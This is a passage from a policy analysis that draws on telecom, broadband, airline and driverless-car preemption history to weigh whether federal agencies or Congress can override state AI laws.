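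The industry grew from about 16 million subscribers at the end of 1993 to about 109 million at the end of 2000, and the average monthly bill fell from about $61 to $45. But two other changes happened at nearly the same time. The 1993 law also authorized the FCC to auction radio spectrum, and the companies that bought it soon began competing in markets that had been limited to two carriers. Digital networks could also fit several calls into a channel that had carried one. Mobile phones spread just as fast in much of Europe, where US state rules had never applied.

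The record therefore doesn't show how much of the growth came from preemption. Prices did fall after the states lost control, which is evidence against the fear behind their petitions. New competitors in mobile service gave customers the protection that the old state rules had been meant to provide. There is no reason to expect competition to protect people from a catastrophic AI risk in the same way, because the people harmed may not be the developer's customers.

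### Antennas and the 1996 exposure limits

Congress treated safety differently. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 left cities their zoning power over antennas, but if an antenna meets the FCC's limits on radio-frequency emissions, a city can't regulate it because of the emissions' environmental effects. A city may reject a tower because it would spoil a historic street, but not because residents fear the radiation. As with the Iowa pipeline setbacks, whether a rejection is legal can depend on the council's reasons.

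The FCC adopted its limits on radio exposure in August 1996. They are based on experiments in which animals' behavior changed once their bodies absorbed about 4 watts of radio energy per kilogram. The FCC divided that by 10 for workers and by 50 for the public, which gives the public a whole-body limit of 0.08 watts per kilogram. Phones have a separate limit of 1.6 watts per kilogram, averaged over any single gram of tissue. Critics dispute the method's assumption that harm comes mainly from heating.

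A safety factor of 50 may well be ample, but if it isn't, nobody outside the FCC can act. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, recommended in 2012 that the FCC reassess the limits. The FCC opened an inquiry in 2013 and closed it in December 2019 without changing them.

In *Environmental Health Trust v. FCC* (2021), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 that the FCC had not adequately explained its decision to keep its 1996 limits on radiofrequency exposure. The FCC had relied on brief assurances from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the limits were safe. The court accepted the FCC's treatment of the cancer evidence but found that the FDA's assurances did not address evidence of other harms. It told the FCC to better justify its phone-testing procedures and to address children, long-term exposure, the spread of wireless devices since 1996 and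 environmental effects. The dissenting judge thought the FCC was entitled to rely on the FDA.

The court took no position on whether the limits are safe, and it left them in force. By August 2025, four years after the ruling, the FCC had issued neither the explanation nor new limits. A resident who won in court got only an order for better reasons, and cities remained subject to the ceiling the whole time. To avoid this with a federal AI standard, Congress could make preemption lapse whenever the agency misses a deadline for reviewing the standard.

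The exposure limits have also preempted a rule that only required a warning. Berkeley, California, made phone shops tell customers that carrying a switched-on phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. A federal appeals court let the ordinance stand in 2019 because the notice seemed consistent with the FCC's advice. The next year the FCC told the trial court that the notice overstated the risk, and the judge held the ordinance preempted. A state law that makes AI developers disclose a danger could face the same objection if a federal agency had set the standard and thought the disclosure overstated the danger.

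### How the FCC gave up its power over broadband

Net neutrality is the principle that an internet provider should not block or slow lawful websites, or charge them for faster delivery. The FCC's power to require it depends on how broadband is classified under the Communications Act. Title II lets the FCC regulate a "telecommunications service" much as it regulated telephone companies, while Title I gives it very little power over an "information service." Successive administrations moved broadband back and forth between these categories.

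| Date | What happened to broadband |
|---|---|
| 2015 | The FCC classifies it as a telecommunications service and adopts net neutrality rules |
| December 2017 | The FCC votes to reclassify it as an information service, repeal the rules and bar similar state rules |
| October 2019 | *Mozilla v. FCC* upholds the reclassification but strikes down the bar on state rules |
| January 2022 | A federal appeals court lets California enforce its own net neutrality law |
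| April 2024 | The FCC returns broadband to Title II, and another appeals court upholds New York's price law |
| January 2025 | The Sixth Circuit rules that broadband is an information service |

In *Mozilla*, the D.C. Circuit started from the rule that an agency has only the powers Congress gives it. Barring states from regulating is a use of federal power, so the FCC needed authority from Congress to do it. No provision of the Communications Act expressly let the FCC preempt state rules on information services. Title I can support regulation only if it helps the FCC carry out a duty found elsewhere in the act, and the FCC had just argued that the duties in Title II did not apply to broadband.

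The FCC offered two other grounds. The first was a doctrine that lets it override state rules on local service when nobody can separate local from interstate traffic. The court ruled that this doctrine protects regulatory authority the FCC already has but cannot create new authority. The second was a federal policy of leaving broadband unregulated. The court found no such policy in the statute strong enough to displace state law, and the FCC could not substitute its own preference for a decision by Congress. The court left room for companies to argue that a particular state law conflicted with federal law.

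Judge Stephen Williams dissented from this part. He thought that the power to choose between the two classifications included the power to make light regulation effective nationwide. Otherwise the FCC could exclude the states when it imposed a strict national rule but not when it adopted a lenient one. That difference does make deregulation by an agency harder than regulation. But the FCC could have partly avoided the problem by leaving broadband under Title II and declining to apply most of the rules, as it had with mobile service. It chose instead to disclaim the authority altogether, which would make it harder for a later commission to regulate.

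In 2018 another appeals court had ruled the other way, holding that federal policy shielded an internet telephone service from Minnesota's regulators because it was an information service. In 2019 Justice Clarence Thomas questioned whether a mere policy of not regulating could displace state law. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that supports net neutrality, writes in *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* that every court to consider the question for broadband since the reclassification has sided with the states.

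The FCC's other preemption orders in 2018 fared better in court. They gave cities 60 days to approve small wireless antennas on existing structures and 90 days for those on new ones, restricted the fees cities could charge, and declared local moratoria on new telecommunications equipment unlawful. A federal appeals court upheld nearly all of this in 2020, according to the FCC's *Build America* (2026), a notice proposing further rules. The court threw out only parts of the FCC's restrictions on cities' aesthetic requirements. These orders served the same deregulatory aim as the FCC's attempt to preempt state broadband rules, but they had a statute behind them. The act that gave the FCC no power over state broadband rules explicitly forbids states and cities from prohibiting telecommunications service.

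### What states did with the freedom

California passed a net neutrality law in 2018 that was in some respects stricter than the federal rules it replaced. Internet companies sued, but in *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022) the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, refused to block it. The court followed the reasoning in *Mozilla* and added that Congress had not occupied the whole field of interstate communications, parts of which states had long regulated.

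California's law restricted "zero rating," in which a provider exempts certain services from a customer's data limit. AT&T responded in 2021 by ending a program of this kind nationwide, explaining that the internet does not recognize state borders. Customers in Texas therefore lost the exemption because of California's law. One state's law was enough to change AT&T's practice everywhere, whereas carmakers sold one car nationwide only after several states had adopted strict rules. The spillover argument for a federal ceiling is strongest in cases like AT&T's, where a company cannot cheaply separate its customers by state.

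New York went further and regulated prices. Its Affordable Broadband Act caps what providers may charge low-income households at $20 a month, with some exceptions. The industry argued that Congress meant to bar states from regulating the rates of interstate services, and that New York's law conflicted with the FCC's decision to leave broadband largely unregulated. In April 2024 the Second Circuit rejected both arguments and upheld the law over a dissent. It reasoned that once the FCC had classified broadband as an information service, the agency had no authority over broadband rates and so could not stop New York from regulating them.

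The companies had fought the 2015 rules, which left prices alone. Without those rules, they were free of the federal regulator but faced a state price cap, and any other state could impose stricter rules too.

The Sixth Circuit made that position harder to change in January 2025, when it struck down the FCC's 2024 attempt to restore the federal rules. As Spiwak's *Can the Federal Communications Commission Preempt State AI Laws?* describes, a 2024 Supreme Court decision requires judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies. The Sixth Circuit did so and held that broadband is an information service. The FCC could reverse its own 2017 order, but it cannot reverse a court's reading of the statute. The ruling set aside the 2024 order nationwide, so the FCC now has no direct authority over broadband anywhere, and restoring that authority would probably take Congress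 or the Supreme Court.

### The FCC's route around its own classification

The broadband industry now wants the FCC to preempt New York's law through section 253 of the Communications Act, which Congress added in 1996. Section 253 forbids any state or local rule that may "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" a telecommunications service. It lets states protect consumers and public safety if they treat competitors equally, and it lets cities charge fair fees for the use of their streets. Broadband is not a telecommunications service, but the cables that carry it usually carry telephone traffic too.

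ACA Connects, a trade group for smaller cable companies, bases its argument on those shared cables. Suppose a company would earn $60 a month from a household's broadband and $15 from its telephone line, and needs $50 a month to cover the cost of laying the cable. If a state caps broadband at $20, the two services bring in $35, so the company does not build and the household gets no telephone service either. On this theory, a cap on broadband has the effect of prohibiting telephone service. The group wanted the FCC to presume that state rate regulation violates section 253, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cable Group Wants FCC to Preempt State Broadband Rate Laws* (2025).

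The example depends on every household paying the capped price, but New York's cap covers only low-income households. The loss in any town therefore depends on how many households qualify and how many of those would otherwise have bought a more expensive service. The theory also has no obvious limit. Taxes, wage laws and electricity rates all affect whether a cable is worth laying, and nobody thinks section 253 overrides them.

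In June 2026 the FCC proposed new rules under section 253. They would presume that a state or city breaks the law if it takes more than 120 days to approve a wired network, and they would limit its fees to its actual costs. Another proposal would stop governments from adding requirements because a cable also carries broadband. In explaining that proposal, the FCC cites state regulation of broadband rates as an example of a burden that discourages construction. *FCC Proposes National Standards for Wireline Access to Rights-of-Way* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, interprets this as making such regulation presumptively unlawful. But the proposed presumption covers only requirements that exceed the limits on approval times and fees, so it would not cover a cap on broadband prices. The FCC may be preparing for a broader final rule, or it may have repeated an industry comment.

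Commissioner Anna Gomez doubts that the FCC can preempt state and local requirements through a general rule. She points out that section 253 tells the FCC to preempt a particular requirement after finding that it breaks the law, which suggests case-by-case decisions (Gomez 2026, *Statement of Commissioner Anna Gomez*). She still voted to ask for comments, and the comment period closed in November. A Minneapolis suburb, opposing a provider's separate request, told the FCC that it could not act because broadband is not a telecommunications service (Law360, *Bid For FCC Preemption 'Dead On Arrival,' Minn. City Says*). The cable industry maintains that the FCC has the authority to preempt (Law360, *Cable Biz Insists FCC Can Preempt Broadband Rate Regs*). The FCC had not issued a final rule by early December.

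Conditions on federal grants have already deterred some state regulation that federal law could not prevent. The Commerce Department's telecommunications office, which runs a $42.45 billion broadband construction program, said that states must exempt companies receiving the grants from price rules like New York's. California legislators dropped a similar bill after learning of the condition, but New York kept its law.

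### What happened to investment

The FCC says that its 2018 orders on local permits led to enormous investment, including "a record-high $94.7 billion" in 2023. That figure comes from USTelecom, a trade association of broadband companies, which had put the 2022 total higher, at $102.4 billion. Even if 2023 had been a record year, the orders might not have been the cause. Between 2018 and 2023, the pandemic moved work and school online, wireless companies built new networks, and the federal government increased its subsidies. A better test would compare investment in cities whose slow procedures the orders changed with investment in cities that had always processed permits quickly.

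National broadband investment changed too little after the repeal of federal net neutrality rules to settle whether the repeal affected it. By USTelecom's count, investment rose by about $3 billion to $80 billion in 2018, the year the rules ended, and slipped to about $78 billion in 2019. Supporters of the repeal pointed to the increase and opponents to the decline. The economist Wolfgang Briglauer and colleagues found a much larger effect when they compared wealthy countries, with net neutrality rules reducing investment in fiber networks by 22 to 25 percent. But countries that adopt such rules differ in other ways. The rules they studied were also national, so the study measures the loss of investment from regulation itself, which would be much the same if the rule came from Washington rather than a state.

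The best evidence on differing state rules would be a comparison of California with similar states after 2021, when its law took effect. New York's price cap is a smaller but clearer example. When the cap took effect in January 2025, AT&T stopped offering its wireless home internet service in the state, which reduced choice for some New Yorkers, including people who did not qualify for the low price. A study by the consulting firm Cartesian, commissioned by ACA Connects, found that even a $30 cap would materially reduce the building of new networks. AT&T's withdrawal is better evidence, because ACA Connects opposes caps and the study is a projection, but it concerns one service from one company.

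This evidence shows that a state price rule can drive out a particular service. A disclosure rule is much less likely to do so, because a company can comply without losing revenue on each customer. The evidence does not support the claim that the absence of a federal ceiling stopped broadband investment.

### How Congress deregulated the airlines

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 also removed state rules without putting new federal ones in their place. Congress made that decision itself, and the act has lasted. It phased out federal control of fares and routes over several years and barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services." Bullock stresses that it changed little else. Federal safety regulation continued, and states kept their laws on damaged luggage, airport zoning, the duties of airport security staff, and maneuvering planes on public highways.

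Congress also had evidence, some of it from the states. Before 1978 a federal board set fares for interstate flights, but it had no authority over airlines that flew only within one state. Pacific Southwest Airlines in California and Southwest in Texas charged much less than interstate airlines did on routes of similar length. Legislators could see what lighter regulation had done to fares before they extended it to the country, a comparison that a federal ceiling covering every flight would have prevented.

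The courts expanded even this narrow bar. The act displaced state laws "relating to" rates, routes and services, and in 1992 the Supreme Court held that states could not use their consumer protection laws against misleading advertisements for air fares. The federal Department of Transportation became the main protection for deceived passengers. Butler's objection to the House child-safety bills concerned the same kind of phrase. A drafter who wants to deregulate narrowly should list the state laws to be displaced and avoid "relating to."

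The airline act and the 2017 broadband order were both meant to stop states from undoing federal deregulation. Congress had the power to do this, even under the limit in *Murphy*, but the FCC did not, because Congress had never authorized it to do so for information services.

### What agencies can do about state AI laws

The administration has asked two agencies to preempt state AI laws, which the FCC could not do with state broadband laws. Executive Order 14365 told the FCC to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws, and it prompted the FTC's proposed statement on AI accuracy. The order does not expand either agency's powers, so whether they can preempt state laws depends on the authority Congress has already given them.

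The FCC has the weaker claim. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), AI would most naturally count as an information service, which the FCC lacks authority to regulate. If so, the reasoning in *Mozilla* applies directly, and the FCC cannot write a national disclosure rule or stop California from writing one. FCC chair Brendan Carr said that the agency would open the proceeding and was "open-minded on where that goes," according to FedScoop.

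Section 253 offers another theory, and in September 2025 the FCC asked whether state AI laws might effectively prohibit telecommunications service. The trade publication PYMNTS reports that supporters, including telephone companies, argue that carriers now use AI to manage networks, detect fraud and answer customers, so rules on AI could get in the way of building networks. A state law could conceivably do that, for example by banning automated control of network traffic. But the laws at issue concern matters such as rent-setting software, scams and the use of people's likenesses. Twenty-three attorneys general told the FCC that none was "remotely related" to limiting the entry or operation of networks, according to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption*. None of the four proposals in the June 2026 notice concerns AI laws.

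Spiwak's conclusion is more credible because he wants a single national framework and thinks state AI laws raise costs, yet still finds it "highly unlikely" that the FCC would succeed. He warns that stretching the act could greatly expand the FCC's powers, which a later commission might use to regulate AI companies heavily. He also notes that in 2015, under a Democratic majority, the FCC tried to override state laws that restricted cities from running their own broadband networks. It lost in the Sixth Circuit because the provision it relied on did not clearly authorize preemption, so the FCC has failed at this under majorities of both parties.

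The FTC has a stronger legal position than the FCC because it has authority over deceptive business practices, including those of AI companies. But the FTC Act contains no preemption clause, and states have enforced their own laws against deception alongside it for decades. Under Arnold & Porter's reading of the proposed statement, a company could not defend a deceptive change to its model by showing that state law required the change. The FTC has the same concern about Colorado's revised act, which may hold developers liable when customers use their products to discriminate.

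Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), writing for 21 attorneys general, disputes the premise that shaping a model's output is deceptive. The letter argues that developers already do this, for example by blocking help with weapons, without anyone calling it deception, and that customers expect products to comply with the law. It also quotes the Supreme Court's 1986 ruling in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* that an agency may preempt only "within the scope of its congressionally delegated authority." *Mozilla* rests on the same principle. Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, argues that the FTC would need a long formal rulemaking, not a policy statement, to preempt anything.

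An FTC policy statement can still affect companies, which may prefer to avoid an investigation. But a state attorney general can enforce a state law the day after the statement comes out, and a court would have to find a real conflict before stopping the state.

The December order also uses money to influence states, as the broadband program did. It directs the Commerce Department to withhold broadband funds meant for purposes other than construction from states with AI laws it considers onerous. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, estimates these funds at more than $21 billion and thinks this part of the order has the most potential to affect state legislation. The states most likely to give in are smaller conservative ones with large rural populations, which need the money but whose AI laws worry the administration least. California and New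 York can afford to refuse the money and keep their laws.

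## Driverless cars: federal rules for the vehicle, state rules for the road

The FCC could not displace state broadband rules because it had disclaimed authority over broadband. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has ample authority over car safety but has never set a standard for how well software must drive. States have therefore decided whether driverless cars may operate, and their decisions differ enough to compare.

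### A ceiling that arrives one standard at a time

Under a 1966 statute, NHTSA writes safety standards for new vehicles, including standards for brakes, lights and airbags. Manufacturers certify their own cars as compliant. NHTSA does not approve a model before it goes on sale, but it can test cars afterwards, investigate defects and order recalls.

The preemption clause, 49 U.S.C. 30103(b), applies only when a federal standard is in effect. A state may then keep its own standard for the "same aspect of performance" only if it is "identical" to the federal one, though a government may demand more of the vehicles it buys for its own use. The law's original wording defined the federal standards as minimums, so Ford may build better brakes than the federal rule requires, but Ohio may not make it do so. The Supreme Court has ruled both ways on whether someone hurt by a car that met the federal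 minimum can still sue.

The vehicle safety statute sets a narrower ceiling than the Clean Air Act. EPA argues that states may not limit greenhouse gases from new cars even after EPA has repealed its own limits. Under the safety statute, a state loses its power over brakes when NHTSA adopts a brake standard, but keeps its power over anything NHTSA has not regulated. Preemption extends only as far as the federal rule, as Bullock recommends for AI.

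States also license drivers, register vehicles, write traffic laws and require insurance. In *State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance*, Smith (2026) counts 38 states with laws on liability coverage for driverless cars. State officials largely accept the division between federal and state roles. *NHTSA Introduces New Automated Vehicle Framework*, an article in the AASHTO Journal, which is published by the association of state transportation departments, describes vehicle design as a federal responsibility and the rules of the road as a matter for state and local governments.

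### When the equipment is also the driver

The division assumes that a person drives the car. An automated driving system is equipment, which NHTSA regulates, but it does the job that states test and license people to do. In *Automated Vehicles 3.0* (2018), the U.S. Department of Transportation announced that it would interpret the word "driver" to include an automated system.

A brake rule that NHTSA proposed in June 2026 shows where regulation of the vehicle meets regulation of driving. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the proposal would drop the requirement for a hand or foot brake control in vehicles that no human will ever drive, but keep the same stopping distances. NHTSA treated whether the software brakes appropriately in a given situation as a separate question. Stopping distance is a property of the car, but an examiner judges the decision to brake in a driving test.

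The invented state rules below show how the line could move.

| State rule for robotaxis | Today | If NHTSA adopts a standard for driving skill |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in a shorter distance than the federal brake standard allows | Preempted | Preempted |
| Pass a state test on yielding to fire engines | Probably stands, because no federal standard covers it | Must be identical if the federal standard covers the same skill |
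| Pay a fine for blocking a fire engine | Stands | Probably stands |
| Carry $5 million of insurance | Stands | Stands |

Without a new act of Congress, NHTSA could therefore displace part of what states now do. The department's September 2026 strategy leaves the federal and state roles as they are, but Fischer (2026) reports in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* that NHTSA is preparing to ask for comments on minimum standards for driving competence. The strategy also treats a traffic violation by a driverless car as possible evidence of a safety defect, so a robotaxi that runs a red light could lead to both a state penalty and a federal recall. States have had to adapt too. California police who stop a driverless car have no driver to ticket, so since July 2026 they have been able to send the company a notice of the violation.

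The House's draft AI bill would face the same difficulty in separating a model's development from its deployment.

### Why Congress failed in 2017 and 2018

The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote in September 2017, and a Senate committee approved its counterpart, the AV START Act, a month later. Both would have barred state rules on the design, construction or performance of driverless cars, even where NHTSA had no standard. Companies would have had to submit safety reports, but NHTSA could not have kept a car off the road just because it found the report unconvincing. A manufacturer whose car doesn't meet a federal standard, for example because it has no steering wheel, can ask NHTSA for permission to sell up to 2,500 a year. The House bill would have raised that limit in stages to 100,000, and the Senate bill to 80,000.

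Several Democratic senators blocked a quick vote on AV START. They objected to its weak safety requirements, its preemption of state law, and contracts that could force injured passengers into arbitration instead of court. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, which made a light federal regime harder to defend. Supporters tried and failed to attach the bill to a spending package in December 2018, and both bills expired with that Congress.

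In *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Frazier and Thierer, who also argue for preempting state AI laws, blame the bills' failure on bad-faith arguments from unions, trial lawyers, insurers and safety groups. But the objection to preemption had a real basis. Ordinarily a state loses authority over an aspect of a car when a federal standard replaces its own. The bills would have removed state authority over the whole subject at once and left the federal standards for later, which is the arrangement Glicksman and Levy distrust most.

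### What Congress and NHTSA have done since

In January 2026 Representatives Bob Latta, a Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Democrat, released a new SELF DRIVE Act. It would be the first federal statute dedicated to the safety of driverless cars, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The bill would create safety standards, preempt state laws on driverless cars and allow cars without steering wheels, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Tesla and Honda supported it in statements Briceno quotes for Fox News, while unions opposed it. A House panel advanced it 12 to 11 in February. Dingell withdrew her sponsorship and voted no, though she predicted an eventual bipartisan law, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026).

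Driverless trucks did much better in May, when another House committee voted 62 to 2 for a highway bill that contained a federal framework for them. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes the framework's terms. The department would have two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show, in a documented "safety case," that a truck drives at least as safely as a human. Trucks carrying hazardous materials and vehicles carrying mainly children would need a person on board, and remote drivers would need commercial licenses. Existing federal preemption of state truck safety rules would extend to driverless trucks.

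The contrast fits Vogel's account, in which industry gets preemption by accepting stronger duties. But a $580 billion highway bill attracts votes for many other reasons, and federal law had already displaced much state regulation of trucks, so states had less authority to lose.

Neither bill had become law by the summer. In late July the advocacy group Transportation for America (2026) reported that Congress had given up on a new highway law for the year and was moving to extend the old one. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked for driverless-vehicle provisions in any extension, according to Roads & Bridges' *What Transportation Priorities Does USDOT Want in an IIJA Extension?*. A narrower House bill, covered in ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026), would set national standards to stop robotaxis from obstructing emergency crews.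 Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

In June NHTSA withdrew a voluntary federal program for driverless cars that the Biden administration had proposed in its final days. Industry comments had suggested that few companies would join, and safety groups had objected that a voluntary program was too weak. NHTSA has also proposed changes to standards that assume a car has a driver, such as those on windshield wipers and gear displays. In October it proposed rules for equipment, including cyan lights, on cars that only software can drive (Carter, 2026, *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*).

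Rules on driving skill are much further off. In July NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million partnership with an engineering consortium to gather data for them. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* describes the project as a step toward a single national standard, which would replace a patchwork of state rules that the agency says stifles innovation. After gathering the data, NHTSA would request comments, propose a rule and then issue a final one. Until then it relies on investigations and on crash reports, which it has required from companies since 2021. In May it opened an investigation into Avride, whose cars had crashed in Texas. According to Bode (2026), a critic of Tesla, NHTSA was investigating in September whether the company's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, was violating federal standards in Austin. Bode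 accuses Tesla of refusing to seek an exemption. Because companies certify their own cars, such a dispute can begin after the cars have started carrying passengers.

### Uber leaves California

When one state regulates an activity and its neighbor does not, a company can move, as Uber did with its self-driving car tests. In December 2016 Uber began testing self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without the permit California required, arguing that cars with a person watching from the driver's seat did not need one. Within about a week the state revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber trucked them to Arizona. Arizona required no such permit, and its governor, Doug Ducey, publicly welcomed the cars. Uber obtained a California permit in March 2017 and resumed some testing in the state, but Arizona became a main base.

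On the night of March 18, 2018, one of the Volvos struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The NTSB reported in November 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as an unknown object, a vehicle and a bicycle, and restarted its prediction of her path each time the label changed, because Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before hard braking, to avoid false alarms, and switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. Uber relied on the operator to intervene, but the operator was looking at a phone.

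The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing causes it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing. It recommended that Arizona require companies to submit an application with a plan for managing the risk of inattentive operators, and have experts review it. At the federal level, NHTSA invited companies to publish assessments of their own safety but neither required nor evaluated them, and the NTSB asked it to do both.

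California's permit might not have saved Herzberg. The state required trained test drivers, insurance, and reports of crashes and of occasions when the operator had to take over, but it had no expert review of how companies kept operators attentive, so the same car and operator might have passed there. The case is better evidence that a strict state cannot control what a company does in a neighboring state. Axios' *States are sewing a patchwork of AV regulations*, written while the federal bill was stuck in the Senate, describes companies comparing states to decide where to test. The mandatory assessment that the NTSB recommended would have been a federal floor, applying to Uber in both Arizona and California.

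### Cruise and the power to withdraw a permit

A crash involving Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors (GM), allows a closer comparison of state and federal powers because both governments responded to it. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody in it. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

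| Date | Response to the Cruise crash |
|---|---|
| October 13, 2023 | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) receives the full video |
| October 16 | NHTSA opens a defect investigation into Cruise cars and pedestrians |
| October 24 | The DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits, and the state utilities commission suspends its passenger permit |
| October 26 | Cruise stops its driverless cars in every state |
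| November | Cruise recalls the software in 950 cars |
| September 2024 | NHTSA announces a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports |

California took Cruise's cars off its roads in 22 days because it could withdraw the company's permit once it judged the cars unsafe and the company misleading. The DMV found that Cruise had at first shown officials video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this finding. NHTSA had no permit to withdraw, so to force a recall it would have had to establish a defect, which Cruise could contest. The agency could, however, ask a court for an emergency order.

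But California's order had no effect in Arizona or Texas, where Cruise also ran driverless cars. Cruise chose to stop those cars two days later. The federal recall was slower but covered the whole fleet, in every state. The two governments also depended on each other. The DMV said it learned about the dragging from another government agency.

California's permits did much less to keep a careless company out. In August 2023, less than two months before the crash, the state utilities commission allowed Cruise and its rival Waymo to charge for driverless rides around the clock in San Francisco, despite the city fire department's objection that the cars were interfering with emergency crews. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

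Texas has since moved toward California's approach. Companies there once needed no state permission to run driverless cars, but a law that took effect in 2026 requires an authorization, which the state can suspend. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that, that spring, a Waymo car in Houston tried to drive the wrong way in a carpool lane and another drove into flood water in Texas. Waymo recalled about 3,500 vehicles after a flooding incident, so a fault that appeared in one state led to a correction everywhere.

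### How safe Waymo's cars are

The case for speeding up deployment depends on whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers. Almost all the evidence concerns Waymo, a sister company of Google. Kristofer Kusano and other Waymo researchers compared the crash rates of its cars over 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers in the same cities on similar roads. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death and 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. None of the 11 crash types studied was significantly more common. Waymo's running tally reached 127 million miles in September 2025, with roughly 90 percent fewer serious-injury crashes and 80 percent fewer crashes with any injury.

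The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo made a separate comparison using insurance claims. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo faced two bodily injury claims, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers. Claims are a useful check because insurers decide who was at fault, while police records miss many minor crashes by human drivers.

Waymo employees took part in all of these studies, and the company supplied the mileage. The crash counts are harder to manipulate because they come from reports NHTSA requires, though Cruise's penalty shows that a company can file an incomplete one. The gap is too large for plausible errors in the benchmark to explain. The evidence on deaths is weaker because Americans die in crashes at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, so 127 million miles would ordinarily produce only one or two deaths, too few to compare.

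Crash rates also leave out some of what worries cities, such as deaths that may result when a robotaxi blocks an ambulance. In July 2026 NHTSA's administrator wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency crews, as quoted in Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

Waymo built this record under both California's permits and Arizona's much lighter rules, so it is weak evidence of which state's approach is safer. But if state rules delayed driverless cars, the record suggests that the delay did harm.

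### Whether a patchwork slowed deployment

Frazier and Thierer argue that passing either bill in 2017 would have brought driverless cars to more places sooner and saved many lives. They point out that more than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024, and that by April 2026 only ten cities had authorized the cars.

New York supplies some of the best evidence for their side. State law there requires drivers to keep a hand on the steering wheel, which rules out a car without a driver. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2026) reports that Waymo's permit allowed it to test eight vehicles in parts of Manhattan and Brooklyn through March 2026. It also quotes an engineer asking what happens when a car crosses the bridge to New Jersey and the requirements change. Many metropolitan areas straddle a state line, and a robotaxi that can't cross it is much less useful.

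State rules also shaped Tesla's robotaxi launch in 2025. The company started in Austin because Texas then required no permit. In the San Francisco area it used human drivers because it lacked the California permits to operate without them. Cities can add obstacles too. The Minneapolis city council voted to require human safety monitors in self-driving taxis but could not override the mayor's veto, according to *Tuesday's Headlines Do the Robot* (Aued, 2026). In Illinois, legislators were still considering a bill to allow tests, according to *Bill aims to study how self-driving vehicles can be integrated* (Malevska, 2026).

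The locations of actual robotaxi services support the claim less well. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) lists six cities where anyone with a smartphone could hail a Waymo.

| State | Main state rule in early 2026 | Cities with public Waymo service |
|---|---|---|
| California | Separate permits to test, deploy and carry passengers | San Francisco, Los Angeles |
| Arizona | Company certifies that its cars can obey traffic law | Phoenix |
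| Texas | No permit, until the new law took effect | Austin |
| Georgia and Florida | No permit to drive without a human | Atlanta, Miami |
| New York | Test permit, and a hand on the wheel | None |

California has the most demanding permits and two of the six cities. Waymo is based there and the state's cities are rich and sunny, so the table doesn't show that permits are harmless. It does suggest that a company can work with a demanding permit, but not with a rule that requires a human driver. California's process also delayed Waymo, which asked the utilities commission in December 2022 for permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco and received it eight months later.

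Eight months is short compared with the time the technology needed. Arizona imposed almost no obstacles on Waymo, but the company began offering rides to selected passengers near Phoenix in 2017 and did not open a fully driverless service to the public until 2020. It added freeway trips for the public only in late 2025. Uber and Argo AI, a joint venture of Ford and Volkswagen, also had permissive states to work in. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, and Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI in 2022, with Ford explaining that profitable self-driving at scale was still a long way off.

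Federal rules have held back some companies more than state law has. GM asked NHTSA for an exemption in 2018 for a car without a steering wheel, and again in 2022 for Cruise's purpose-built van. It never got a decision on the van and shelved it in 2024, citing regulatory uncertainty about its unusual design. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, applied in September 2025 and received the first exemption for a commercial robotaxi on July 30, 2026. According to Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, a federal rule requiring someone to set out warning signs around a disabled truck effectively banned trucks from operating without a human aboard.

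The 2,500-vehicle cap has mattered much less than these delays. Waymo has needed no exemption because its cars still have steering wheels and pedals. Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* reports that Zoox had only 105 vehicles on public roads when NHTSA approved it. The cap would become important if companies wanted to build tens of thousands of cars without manual controls, although Sidley expects exemptions to matter less once NHTSA updates the standards.

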